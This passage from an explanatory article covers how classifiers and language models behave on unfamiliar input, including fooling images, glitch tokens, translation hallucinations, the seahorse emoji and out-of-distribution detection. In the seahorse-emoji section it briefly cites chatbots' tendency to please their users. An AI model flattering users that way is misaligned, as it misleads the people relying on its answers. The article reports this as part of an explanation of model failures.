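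Nguyen and colleagues suspect this happens because a classifier learns the boundaries between classes. The region it assigns to "starfish" can be much larger than the part that contains real starfish, so an image in that region and far from any boundary can score highly even if it is unlike every photograph in the training data. The classifier does not compute how probable the image itself is. A keyboard decoder leaves out the same kind of information when it ignores the overall probability of a series of touches.

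Different networks can share these regions. Nguyen and colleagues trained two networks to label photographs, changing only their random starting values. About 64 per cent of the images made for one network received the same top label from the other, but both networks gave the same label with more than 99 per cent confidence for only 6 per cent of the images.

Retraining the networks with an added class for fooling images gave mixed results. The digit network was still as easy to fool after 15 rounds, when fooling images made up a quarter of its training set. The photograph network's median confidence in newly made fooling images fell from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent, but it also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with the same pattern generator into the fooling class. It had learned to recognise the generator's style, which would not necessarily protect it against nonsense in another style.

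### Why other measures of uncertainty also level off

The top probability is one way to measure uncertainty. Another is to compare several networks, on the theory that they will agree on familiar input and disagree on unfamiliar input. An ensemble consists of separately trained networks. A method called dropout takes less computation because it runs one network repeatedly, with different units switched off at random.

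*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) proves that these methods have a related weakness. When a single input feature increases without limit, four common measures of uncertainty settle at fixed values: the top probability, the variance between the networks' predictions, the entropy of the average prediction (how evenly its probability is spread), and mutual information, which is meant to isolate uncertainty about the model itself. This might happen if a hospital's model received one extreme measurement.

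Far from the data, the prediction of each ReLU network in an ensemble stops changing, so any measure calculated from those predictions must stop changing too. Suppose that three networks each become almost certain. If they all choose class A, the ensemble is almost certain as well. If two choose A and one chooses B, the average stays at about 67 per cent for A and 33 per cent for B however far the input moves. The theorem therefore shows that an ensemble's uncertainty does not keep rising with distance, but not that the ensemble always ends up overconfident.

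The proof assumes that every logit in the last region depends on the growing feature. This assumption can fail where the boundary between two classes runs parallel to that feature's axis. Ulmer and Cinà illustrated their result with artificial data with only two features. Most methods showed large areas of constant uncertainty beyond the data, but these areas were less apparent in an ensemble trained to have varied members.

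An ensemble can also fail on valid images. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the predictions of three networks with different designs, and their program still found fooling images for 231 of 1,000 classes with a confidence of at least 90 per cent.

### Why confidence often falls on unfamiliar images

Pearce and colleagues report that softmax confidence works fairly well for telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones. The usual score is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar image as more uncertain than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Softmax confidence scores from 75 to 99 per cent, depending on the images and the network, and methods designed for the task typically add only 1 to 5 points.

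They explain this by what happens in the last layer. A network turns an image into a final list of numbers, or vector, and compares it with a learned vector for each class. Leaving the bias aside, the logit for class *i* is

$$z_i = \lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert\cos\theta_i$$

where *h* is the final vector for the image, *w*ᵢ is the vector for the class, the double bars stand for length, and θᵢ is the angle between the two vectors. A class receives a high logit when *h* is long and points in nearly the same direction as *w*ᵢ.

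Training tends to spread the class vectors evenly, which leaves plenty of space between them where no class scores much higher than the others. To test whether the spacing matters, Pearce and colleagues trained networks on three digits with the class vectors fixed in different positions, then tested them with pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar input. All the networks classified more than 99 per cent of the digits correctly. The score for detecting clothing was 98.9 per cent with evenly spread vectors, but between 69.5 and 73.6 per cent with three uneven arrangements.

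The earlier layers also filter the input, because they learn to respond to features that distinguish the training classes. Unfamiliar images usually lack those features or combine them in unusual ways, so the final vector is shorter or points between the classes. In the example with logits of 0.5*t* and 0.2*t*, let *t* now be the length of the final vector. A familiar image with a *t* of 10 has a confidence of 95 per cent, while an unfamiliar one with a *t* of 1 has only 57 per cent. The same formula that raises confidence for magnified inputs therefore lowers it when an image has few of the features the network has learned.

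The filter sometimes fails because an unfamiliar image and a familiar one produce nearly the same final vector, so no measure based on that vector can tell them apart. Pearce and colleagues estimated that this overlap accounted for 7.4 percentage points of the average shortfall from a perfect detection score, and that vectors in regions of misleadingly high confidence accounted for 4.2 points. The second figure also includes the effect of real ambiguity between training classes. Extrapolation, which the theorem describes, was therefore the smaller problem on these images.

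Networks first trained on a large, varied collection of photographs had almost no overlap and averaged 99.5 per cent. But Pearce and colleagues tested these networks on different collections, such as satellite images, flowers and pets, which may be easier to tell apart.

### Drifting towards the best constant guess

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as the signal from the input weakens, a model's predictions often drift towards the best guess it could make without using the input. For a classifier, that guess gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training data. If a tenth of the training images were cars, the classifier would give a heavily distorted image a probability of about 10 per cent of being a car.

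The researchers measured how unfamiliar a set of inputs was by training a simple model to tell those inputs apart from the training data. Across eight datasets, predictions were generally closer to the constant guess when the inputs were more unfamiliar. The changes tested included blur, sketches in place of photographs, and patients from another country.

The explanation resembles the filter that Pearce and colleagues describe. In the networks that Kang and colleagues examined, signals from unfamiliar images lined up less well with the learned weights than signals from familiar images did, and shrank as they passed through the layers. The output then depended mainly on the biases, which do not change with the input. When the researchers set the signal in a late layer to zero, the output was close to the best constant guess.

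There were exceptions. Digits that a program had altered to mislead the network produced stronger signals than normal digits, and predictions further from the constant guess. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs behaved as expected when the researchers blurred the pictures, but it estimated higher ages when they added random specks. The researchers suggest that the network may have learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

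The evidence for text is limited. Kang and colleagues used only one text dataset, of Amazon reviews, and their unfamiliar set included only reviews the model had misclassified. Models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could have moved the predictions closer to the constant guess.

A constant guess can also be a confident one. If 95 per cent of a spam filter's training messages were legitimate, its best constant guess would be "legitimate" with 95 per cent confidence. If the filter drifted towards that guess, it would classify messages it could not interpret as legitimate with high confidence. Similarly, a next-word predictor would drift towards words that are common everywhere, much as the prototype of Smart Reply fell back on "I love you".

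### Different kinds of distance

These results seem to conflict, but they concern different ways of being far from the training data.

| How the input differs | Signal in the last layers | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The same input multiplied by a growing factor | Grows without limit | Tends to 100% |
| Images of another kind, or blurred images | Usually weaker or in unusual combinations | Usually falls, but often stays too high |
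| Images altered by a program to raise confidence | Often stronger | Can be close to 100% |

The proofs are also compatible, because Kang and colleagues assume inputs of limited size, while Hein and colleagues need inputs that can grow without limit. Pearce and colleagues doubt that extreme magnification matters much for images, text or sound, whose values have fixed ranges. They also ask whether a digit should count as unfamiliar merely because its pixels are brighter.

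Other data can have a much wider range. A patient's weight entered in grams instead of kilograms is a thousand times too large, and a medical model that does not check its inputs could then be in the situation that Ulmer and Cinà describe. For photographs, the greater everyday risk is an unfamiliar object that shares features with a known one.

### How far this applies to language models

The theorem does not carry over directly to language models. Their input is a sequence of tokens from a fixed list, and each token stands for a fixed set of learned numbers. A user can type a strange word, but not one whose numbers are a thousand times as large. For a given maximum length, the number of possible inputs is finite, so inputs cannot grow without bound as they do in the theorem. Ulmer and Cinà acknowledge that reasoning in the limit is not available for inputs that consist of categories. Transformers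 also contain attention layers, which multiply values computed from the input by one another, so the network as a whole is not made of flat pieces.

Many language models also use layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales a vector so that its numbers have an average of zero and a fixed spread. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) studied its effect on networks that predict a single number, in the idealised case where the networks are infinitely wide and trained until they stop improving. Without normalisation, some training sets make the output, averaged over the random starting values of the parameters, grow without limit as the input moves further from the training examples. A single normalisation layer anywhere in the network keeps this average within a finite bound, whatever the training data.

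Small real networks behaved the same way. Those without normalisation continued the trend they had at the edge of the data, while those with it soon levelled off. But the guarantee depends on how training works. Ziomek and colleagues also show that no single bound covers every set of parameters that fits the data equally well.

A bounded output can still be wrong. A network whose predictions levelled off at age sixteen would predict adult heights better than one whose predictions kept rising, but only because people stop growing. One of the three test datasets in the experiment followed a straight line, and if that line continued, the network without normalisation would have been more accurate.

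The design of some language models, such as GPT-2, implies that their logits are bounded, because these models normalise their final vector just before computing the logits. If the normalised vector has 1,000 numbers with an average of zero and a variance of one, its length is about 31.6. If each word's vector has a length of 1, every logit must then lie between −31.6 and 31.6. Real models also have learned scaling factors, which change these figures but still leave a finite bound.

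That bound is too loose to prevent extreme confidence. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, if the top word's logit is ahead of all the others by the same gap *g*, its probability is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+29{,}999\,e^{-g}}$$

A gap of 10 gives 42 per cent, and a gap of 15 gives 99.1 per cent. Logits can easily differ by either amount.

Normalising the final vector could also hide a sign that the input is unfamiliar. If an unfamiliar input produces a short vector, normalisation stretches it to the standard length, so a weak signal alone can no longer make the model less confident. Confidence can still fall if the vector's direction doesn't favour any particular word. Kang and colleagues found that unfamiliar images still weakened the signal in small networks with layer normalisation, but they did not test this in a model that predicts words.

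Language models do become nearly certain in practice, for example when the context repeats the same sentence many times. Such a context is unusual, but predicting another repetition is reasonable because it is the most likely continuation. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models are also nearly certain without good reason, because neither the theorem nor the bound on the logits answers that question.

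## What large language models do with input they were barely trained on

Some input is very rare even in the huge amount of text that large language models learn from. A token may have hardly appeared in training, a message may consist of common characters that almost nobody sends on their own, or a task may differ slightly from the version that people usually describe on the web. Users can also ask for something that has no correct output, such as an emoji that doesn't exist.

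### How a token gets into the vocabulary but not into the training text

Developers usually build the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, separately from the model. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes, which in English text are single characters. It finds the most frequent pair of adjacent tokens in a sample of text, merges them into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. The model then trains on a different, usually larger, collection of text. If a string was common in the tokenizer's sample but is missing from the model's training text, the vocabulary contains a token that the model never learns to use.

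A single file can be enough to create a token that a model barely sees in training. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) examined StarCoder2, an open model for computer code whose tokenizer data is public. They traced several very long tokens to one document, which repeated a string of mock Latin to show how long a Java variable name can be. Tokens for Swiss German dialect words came from one program's list of Wordle solutions.

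The best-known examples are Reddit usernames. In GPT-2's vocabulary, " SolidGoldMagikarp", including the space before it, is a single token. Readers who commented on *solidgoldmagikarp plus prompt generation* traced it and several similar tokens to r/counting, a Reddit forum where people take turns counting upwards. Willison notes in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* that the forum's most active member, davidjl123, made 163,477 posts there. The commenters think OpenAI built its tokenizer from text that included the forum, then filtered out posts containing little but numbers before training the model. This explanation fits the evidence, but it is a reconstruction by people outside OpenAI.

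Merging also leaves fragments in the vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary contains " TheNitromeFan", another username, and " TheNitrome", an intermediate token used to build it. The tokenizer encodes the full name as the longer token, so the shorter one rarely or never appears in the model's training input.

### What training does to a token that never appears

A model stores an input vector for each token and uses it whenever the token appears in the text. The prediction does not depend on the vectors of absent tokens, so training has no reason to adjust them, and the vector of a token that never appears stays at its random starting value. Many developers also apply weight decay, which shrinks the parameters by a tiny fraction *r* at each step. If nothing else changes a vector, the share of its length that remains after *n* steps is

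$$(1-r)^n$$

With an *r* of 0.00001 and 300,000 steps, about 5 per cent remains. In both cases, the later layers receive a vector they have not learned to use.

Most models have a second vector for each token, which they use to calculate its logit as a possible next token. Training changes this output vector at every step. The penalty *L* that training tries to reduce is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct next token, and it depends on the logit of token *i* as follows:

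$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i$$

Here *y*ᵢ is 1 if token *i* came next and 0 otherwise. For a token that never comes next, *y*ᵢ is always 0, so the result is always positive and every step pushes the logit down. The model learns to give the token an extremely low probability as output, while the token's input vector remains meaningless. To repeat the token when a user asks, the model would have to both interpret it and produce it.

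Some models, including GPT-2, use the same vector to represent a token as input and to predict it as output. If a token never appears in the training data, its vector still changes in these models, but only because training keeps making them less likely to output that token.

### Tokens that ChatGPT could not repeat

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) discovered the problem while grouping GPT tokens by their vectors. The same odd strings kept turning up near the centre of the whole collection. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it replied "distribute". It replied "reception" for " guiActiveUn" and "182" for " TheNitromeFan".

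An older GPT-3 model gave stranger replies. It said it could not hear the user, spelled out unrelated words, and answered "You're a jerk" when asked to repeat "StreamerBot". For " guiActiveUn" it produced "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often, even with greedy decoding. One commenter attributed such variation to low-precision arithmetic, which can change a probability by about 1 per cent from one call to the next. If so, the two replies must have been almost equally probable, as one might expect when the input does little to favour either.

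Rumbelow and Watkins then tested all 50,257 tokens and found 374 that the models failed to repeat. They described about 133 as "truly weird" and 241 as "merely confused". The second group is mostly word fragments, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT repeated as "physics". Phone keyboards make a similar error when they change a rare name into a common word with similar letters.

The reply "182" suggests that some of these tokens may have had a little training. Another commenter found that ChatGPT sometimes treated the r/counting usernames as numbers. Nearly everything around a username on that forum is a number, so a few pages left in the training data could have taught the model only that association.

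### Counting barely trained tokens

Land and Bartolo developed a way to find such tokens automatically. They look for short input vectors, or for output vectors that point in nearly the same direction as those of tokens known to be unused. They then test the most suspicious 2 per cent of tokens with prompts designed to make the model repeat them. If the model gives a token a probability below 1 per cent in every prompt, they count it as confirmed.

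They checked the method on OLMo, an open model with public training data, and its measurements closely followed how often each token occurred in training. When they tested nearly the whole vocabulary, they confirmed 191 tokens as under-trained, and 175 of these were in the 2 per cent that the method had ranked most suspicious. The table gives their counts for some other models and the shares calculated from those counts.

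| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 | 0.02% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 20 | 0.06% |
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 | 0.40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 | 1.23% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 | 1.62% |

GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX each have about 50,000 tokens, but they differ in how many are confirmed to be under-trained. GPT-J's developers reused GPT-2's tokenizer but trained the model on other text, and GPT-J has about three times as many confirmed tokens as GPT-2 XL. One of them is " SolidGoldMagikarp", which was not confirmed for GPT-2 itself. GPT-NeoX has only ten confirmed tokens, and its tokenizer was built from the same collection of text that the model trained on. This supports the view that the main cause is a mismatch between the text used to build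 the tokenizer and the text used to train the model.

The highest counts of under-trained tokens are probably too low. Land and Bartolo tested 2,966 tokens from Qwen1.5 32B and confirmed that 83 per cent were under-trained, so there are likely to be more among the tokens they did not test.

### Glitch tokens in models from 2025 and 2026

Researchers often call these entries glitch tokens. In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose parameters anyone can download. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation, the model's tokenizer has 201,088 tokens and extends the one used for GPT-4o. In *What GPT-OSS leaks about OpenAI's training data* (2025), Lennart Finke found that about 936 of these tokens, roughly 0.5 per cent, have unusually short vectors. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the article objected that several factors affect a vector's length, so length alone does not prove that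 a token was missing from training.

The most recent large test gives much higher figures. For *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models to repeat every token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. They called a token a glitch if the model failed any of the three tasks, and on average 14.9 per cent of tokens were glitches. If only failures to repeat are counted, the share was between 6.8 and 9.6 per cent. Several of the models date from 2026, and they did only slightly better than the older ones.

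Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 tokens in Llama 3 8B, whereas Tang and colleagues count 11,733 repetition failures in Llama 3.1 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. The two tests differ, so these figures do not show that the problem has become twenty times as common since 2024. The newer test accepts only an exact copy, so answering "physics" when asked to repeat "ysics" would be a failure. It also includes parts of characters, which Land and Bartolo left out. Most of the glitch tokens it finds are probably "merely confused".

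The software tries to repair a glitch token by replacing it with several ordinary tokens that spell the same characters, without changing the model. Undoing only the last merge that formed each token fixed between 38 and 44 per cent of glitch tokens in three models. Testing many possible splits and keeping the best one for each token fixed 85 per cent across the ten models. Because the characters stay the same, the failures that were fixed must have come from how the tokenizer divided the string, not from the string itself.

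The errors can affect ordinary work. One model correctly described "fort awesome" as an icon library, but described the glitch token "fortawesome" as a game about building forts. Tang and colleagues also sampled 2,000 glitch tokens in each of five models and set tasks such as answering questions about a name or completing an identifier in code. Accuracy averaged 45.2 per cent before the repair and 67.8 per cent after it.

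But a strange-looking token can also be common in the training data. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) reports groups of ethically worrying words in a small Qwen model, and concludes from the model's parameters that these words appeared too often in its training data.

### Fluent translations of nothing

A translation model can also fail on input made of familiar tokens. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Lee, Firat and colleagues (2018) inserted one extra word into sentences that a model had translated reasonably well. Some of the new translations were fluent but had nothing to do with the source. The researchers called these hallucinations and found that several common model designs produced them. Adding altered sentences to the training data made them much less frequent.

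In July 2018 the technology site Motherboard reported that Google Translate was producing religious prophecies. When users typed "dog" many times and asked for a translation from Maori to English, it returned a passage about the Doomsday Clock, the end times and the return of Jesus. Google said this was simply the result of putting nonsense into the system.

Bayes' rule, which keyboard decoders use to combine touches with context, helps explain why nonsense input produced grammatical English. Under the rule, a translation's ranking depends on how well it fits the source and how probable it is as English. If every translation fits the source equally badly, the ranking depends only on how probable each one is as English.

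Suppose, with invented figures, that the training translations contain a certain Bible verse 100 times as often as the sentence "The dog is asleep". A proper Maori sentence about a sleeping dog might fit "The dog is asleep" a million times better than it fits the verse, which would put "The dog is asleep" ahead by 10,000 to 1. Nineteen repetitions of "dog" fit both translations equally badly, so the verse is ahead by 100 to 1. A swipe keyboard has to rely on its language model in the same way to choose between "pit", "pot" and "put".

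A neural translation model predicts each word from both the source and the words it has already written, rather than calculating these factors separately. If the source gives no usable signal, the model can still continue a sentence from the earlier words. Similarly, an image classifier drifts towards a constant guess when its input is unfamiliar. The religious content probably reflects the training data, since the Bible is one of the few long texts translated into many smaller languages. Outside experts gave this explanation, and Google did not confirm it.

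A string of repeated "dogs" contains almost no information about a translation, whereas a sentence with one extra word still contains nearly all of its original information. The model in Lee and colleagues' experiment failed to use that information. They found unusual patterns in its attention, the mechanism that determines how much each source word influences the next word of the translation.

### A story in reply to three dashes

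Chatbots can do the same when a message contains almost nothing. In July 2026, users noticed that Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, sometimes replied to a stray divider with a long invented text. A post on the blog Austin's Nerdy Things, *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -” and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer*, describes sending it three dashes and receiving a short story of more than 10,000 characters.

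The blogger then tested the model with 649 calls through Amazon's servers and 720 through Anthropic's own.

| Message | Average length of reply, in tokens |
|---|---|
| ## | 1,849 |
| --- | 1,326 |
| -- | 96 |
| - | 91 |
| hi | 34 |

When sent two dashes, the model usually replied that the message looked empty. But in Markdown, a common way of formatting text, three dashes mark a dividing line and "##" marks a heading. Both are very common inside documents, but a user would hardly ever send either as a whole message. When sent either one, the model apparently continued the document instead of answering a person. When the blogger sent a file header ending in "layout: post", one reply began "_id", as if to extend the last word to "post_id".

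Given three dashes and no instructions, the model wrote a document in 7 to 10 of 12 attempts. When a line in the developer's instructions mentioned that it was chatting with a user through a messaging interface, it asked for clarification in all 24 attempts. With the instruction "You are a helpful assistant", it still wrote documents in 9 of 12 attempts. The model needed evidence that the text was part of a conversation, which the three dashes did not provide.

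This was an informal study in which Claude itself ran the tests and drafted the analysis, and some groups contained only a dozen replies. But Hruss's *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026) describes the same behaviour with the message "see the below" followed by a dash. The model continued with text that a user might have sent, such as a mathematical proof or the transcript of a conversation. Hruss at first thought that these were other users' messages, then concluded that the model was filling in an unfinished prompt. Not everyone could reproduce the behaviour. In *What Claude saw below*, Claude sensibly replied to a user's first attempt that nothing had arrived.

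### An emoji that does not exist

Asking for the seahorse emoji poses a different kind of problem, because the question is easy to understand. Unicode, the standard that defines emoji, has never included a seahorse. SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark* (2025) traces the public interest to a post of 6 September 2025 about GPT-5's inability to answer that the emoji doesn't exist. In a typical reply, the chatbot introduced the emoji but printed a unicorn, then retracted it and printed a dragon, a shrimp, a horse and a jellyfish.

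The model's first error is to state that a seahorse emoji exists. *llms and the seahorse emoji* (2025) quotes two possible reasons from Theia Vogel, a programmer who investigated the case. Many people wrongly remember a seahorse emoji, so the training text may include claims that there is one. Or the model may generalise from the many sea animals that do have an emoji. A proposal to add a seahorse emoji failed in 2018.

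The second error happens when the model tries to print the seahorse emoji. According to an explanation quoted in *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, the model has to build a final vector similar to that of the token it will output. For a seahorse emoji, this vector combines "seahorse" with "emoji". The last step compares it with the tokens that exist. There is no seahorse emoji among them, so the best match is a similar emoji.

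As an example with invented numbers, suppose the three numbers in each vector stand for "sea animal", "horse" and "emoji", and the model's final vector is (1, 1, 2). Each token's logit is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the token's vector and the final vector.

| Output | Vector | Logit | Probability | Probability if the emoji existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 3 | 41% | 19% |
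| Horse emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 3 | 41% | 19% |
| The word "seahorse" | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 15% | 7% |
| The word "the" | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 2% | 1% |
| Seahorse emoji | (1, 1, 1) | 4 | – | 53% |

When the right option is missing, softmax divides the probability it would have had among the other options. Models often write an emoji as several tokens, each representing some of its bytes, but the result still has to be a character that exists.

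Once the model has output a fish, the fish becomes part of the context. A fish after "here is the seahorse emoji" is an obvious mistake, so a correction is a likely continuation. But the next attempt needs the same missing symbol and fails the same way. Futurism connected the replies with chatbots' tendency to please their users. That tendency could help explain why a reply begins as if the emoji existed, as could training that rewards guesses, but it doesn't explain why the reply then contains one correction after another.

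A phone keyboard has a similar limit when it offers three listed words in place of an unlisted name. The user can still type the name letter by letter, but nobody can type a seahorse emoji because none exists. The chatbot can still answer correctly by writing "there is no seahorse emoji." Spicker describes the underlying weakness as a gap between a model's knowledge of the world and its knowledge of its own output vocabulary. Training on correct answers about missing emoji could close this gap, but a larger vocabulary would not.

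### Rare tasks and common ones

The examples so far involved an unfamiliar token, an odd message or a missing symbol. It is harder to tell whether an ordinary request can be unfamiliar to a model trained on much of the web. One way to find out is to compare two equally simple tasks, one more common than the other.

One test in *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with another a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 turns "stay" into "fgnl", and a shift of 2 turns it into "uvca". People on internet forums have long used the shift of 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle answers, so it is far more common on the web than the shift of 2. GPT-4 was much better with the shift of 13, although the rule for the shift of 2 is no harder.

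GPT-4 also did better when the hidden text was a probable sentence, decoding 51 per cent of messages correctly, compared with 13 per cent when the sentence was improbable. The rule determines every letter, so the probability of the sentence should make no difference. But a language model tends to produce likely words, as autocorrection does, which helps when the correct word is likely and can introduce errors when it is not.

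Writing out the reasoning reduces the problem without removing it. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, had GPT-4 work through shift ciphers letter by letter. Its accuracy still ranged from 26 to 70 per cent depending on how probable the answer was. Accuracy tended to fall with larger shifts, which suggests that the model was counting and made more errors when it had to count further. It rose again at a shift of 13, which suggests that the model also remembered that common cipher.

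McCoy and colleagues returned to the question in 2024 with o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. It was much better than earlier models at rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word, so a rare task no longer led to near-certain failure. But it was still more accurate when the answer was probable, and it used more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable or the task was rare.

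### The dispute over reasoning outside the training distribution

Outsiders can't tell exactly what a commercial model was trained on. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by training small models from scratch on artificial puzzles. The models learned two operations on short strings of letters. One shifted each letter along the alphabet, and the other moved the letters to new positions. The training examples included the intermediate steps.

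The models were right every time on new strings that needed the familiar operations. Accuracy fell almost to zero when the test required a combination of operations that was missing from training. Strings slightly longer or shorter than those in training also caused failures. The models still wrote steps in the correct format, and sometimes the steps were plausible but the answer was wrong. A little training on the new kind of puzzle quickly restored accuracy. Zhao and colleagues concluded that written reasoning reproduces patterns from the training data and breaks down outside them.

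Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, argued in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?* (2025) that these results are weak evidence about large models. The test models had well under a million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the models people use. He also argued that reasoning depends on language, which lets a model consider alternatives and correct itself, whereas the puzzles only required it to carry out fixed operations. People also make mistakes with unfamiliar puzzles, he added, so a fair test of whether a model's reasoning is real would compare it with people.

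The objection about variety seems the strongest. A model trained on only a few letter puzzles has no examples that could teach it to combine instructions in general, but a large model has millions. The experiment shows that a model can produce correct-looking steps without a general method, and that a perfect score on familiar puzzles would not reveal the lack of one. It does not show how widely a large model's methods apply. The o1 results suggest that they apply beyond the most common tasks but work less well on improbable ones.

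### Which failures remain in 2026

Particular glitch tokens tend to disappear when companies change their models. Rumbelow and Watkins noted on 14 February 2023 that ChatGPT appeared to have been fixed, although an older GPT-3 model still behaved strangely. Willison later found that GPT-4 read " davidjl" as "jndl" or "JDL". GPT-4o, released in 2024, had a new tokenizer, but Land and Bartolo found new problem tokens in it, including some that seem to come from Chinese lottery advertisements. The Claude 3 models, which apparently used a different tokenizer from Claude 2.1, did not have trouble with the tokens that had confused it.

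Tests by Tang and colleagues from October 2026 show that the general problem remains in open models. Tang and colleagues also list GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 as affected, but the evidence for these two is weak. The GPT-6 example is a user's report of endless repetition, which ordinary tokens can also cause. The Opus 5 example is Hruss's post about unfinished messages, which involved common tokens.

In late July 2026, it was still easy to get Opus 5 to invent documents through Anthropic's developer interface. Several users reported that the behaviour had stopped on claude.ai, the company's chat site, but others could still reproduce it there. The published seahorse replies come from September 2025 models, and the translation failures from 2018 systems. GPT-4's cipher scores date from 2023 and 2024, and may no longer apply to the best models, given the progress from GPT-4 to o1.

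## How a model can detect unfamiliar input and decline to answer

Software can avoid some absurd answers by abstaining, which means giving no answer when the chance of being right is too low. Abstention requires a rule for when to decline, and either an estimate of that chance or at least some sign that the input is unfamiliar. Researchers have tried several ways to detect unfamiliar input, but each misses some of it and also rejects some input that the model would have handled well.

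### When a correction is worth making

Suppose that a right correction gains the user an amount *b*, a wrong one costs *c*, and leaving the text alone counts as zero. If *p* is the chance that the correction is right, the average gain is

$$pb-(1-p)c$$

which is positive only when

$$p>\frac{c}{b+c}$$

If a wrong correction does four times as much harm as a right one does good, then *c* = 4*b* and the keyboard should correct only when *p* exceeds 80 per cent. With two candidate words, the 3 to 1 margin for replacing a valid word is equivalent to a threshold of 75 per cent, which is best if *c* = 3*b*.

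The rule depends on an accurate *p*. Suppose that *c* = 4*b* and the model assigns 95 per cent confidence to each correction in a group. If that figure is accurate, each correction gains the user 0.95*b* − 0.05 × 4*b* = 0.75*b* on average. If only 70 per cent of them are right, each one loses 0.5*b* on average, and the user would be better off without them. Raising the threshold to 90 per cent would not help, because the corrections would still pass it at 95 per cent confidence.

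Good calibration on average is not enough either. The earlier model with 80 per cent confidence in every answer got 765 of 900 familiar inputs right, but only 35 of 100 strange ones. If these were corrections with *c* = 4*b*, correcting the familiar inputs would gain 225*b*, and correcting the strange ones would lose the same amount. Software that recognised the strange inputs and left them alone would keep the 225*b*, even if the model did not improve.

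### A threshold on the top probability

The simplest detector uses the model's confidence. The developer picks a threshold, and the software declines to answer whenever the model's highest probability for any answer is below it. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested how well this separates familiar from unfamiliar input, including text. Guessing would score 50 per cent on their detection measure.

| Familiar input | Unfamiliar input | Detection score | Average confidence on unfamiliar input |
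|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of ten kinds of object | Photographs of scenes | 95% | 72% |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 95% | 62% |
| Posts from 15 newsgroups | Posts from 5 other newsgroups | 75% | 65% |
| Words in newspaper articles | Words in tweets | 80% | 81% |
| Words in newspaper articles | Words in blogs | 61% | 93% |

In the last two rows, the model labelled each word as a noun, verb and so on. Blogs are closer in style to newspapers than tweets are, so most of their words and sentences were probably similar to those in the model's training data. A low detection score is less worrying in such a case, because a model may do well on text that differs only slightly from its training data.

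The same threshold can also catch mistakes on familiar input. The network that read handwritten digits misread only 1.69 per cent of them, and its detection score for these errors was 97 per cent. But because errors were so rare, about half of the digits that the detector flagged were false alarms, averaged over the possible thresholds.

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes their method as still hard to beat five years later. But the method cannot detect unfamiliar inputs that a ReLU network classifies with near certainty.

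### Scoring how probable the input is

A second model, called a generative model, can learn to assign a probability to each input image, which a classifier does not do. The software could then decline to answer whenever that probability is very low. Christopher Bishop proposed this in 1994.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that the idea can fail badly. They trained a generative model on photographs of ten kinds of object, such as dogs and trucks, then showed it photographs of house numbers. They measured probability in bits per dimension, which is roughly the number of bits the model would need to encode each colour value in the image, so fewer bits mean a higher probability.

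| Images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| Objects used in training | 3.39 |
| New objects of the same kinds | 3.46 |
| House numbers | 2.39 |

The model assigned the house numbers a higher probability than its own training images. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so a difference of one bit per value adds up to about 3,000 bits, and each bit doubles the probability. A filter that rejected improbable images would have rejected images of dogs and trucks before images of house numbers.

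The same thing happened when a model trained on pictures of clothing received handwritten digits, and two other designs of generative model behaved similarly. The error was present throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have prevented it. However, a model trained on house numbers did not make the reverse error of rating the objects as more probable.

Nalisnick and colleagues trace the difference partly to the average and spread of the pixel values. A simpler case shows how an input can be highly probable and still unlike any example. If 1,000 numbers are drawn independently from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the most probable list is all zeros, with a probability density about *e*⁵⁰⁰ times that of a typical list. Yet nobody drawing such lists would ever see one close to all zeros, because vastly more lists have the usual amount of variation. Images with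 little variation can be near the peak of a model's distribution in the same way.

Text has a similar problem, because the model assigns high probability to the loops that greedy decoding produces. A filter that rejected only improbable text would accept "the day of the day". It would also need to reject text that is too probable, and it would still miss unfamiliar input with a normal probability.

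### Training on unfamiliar examples

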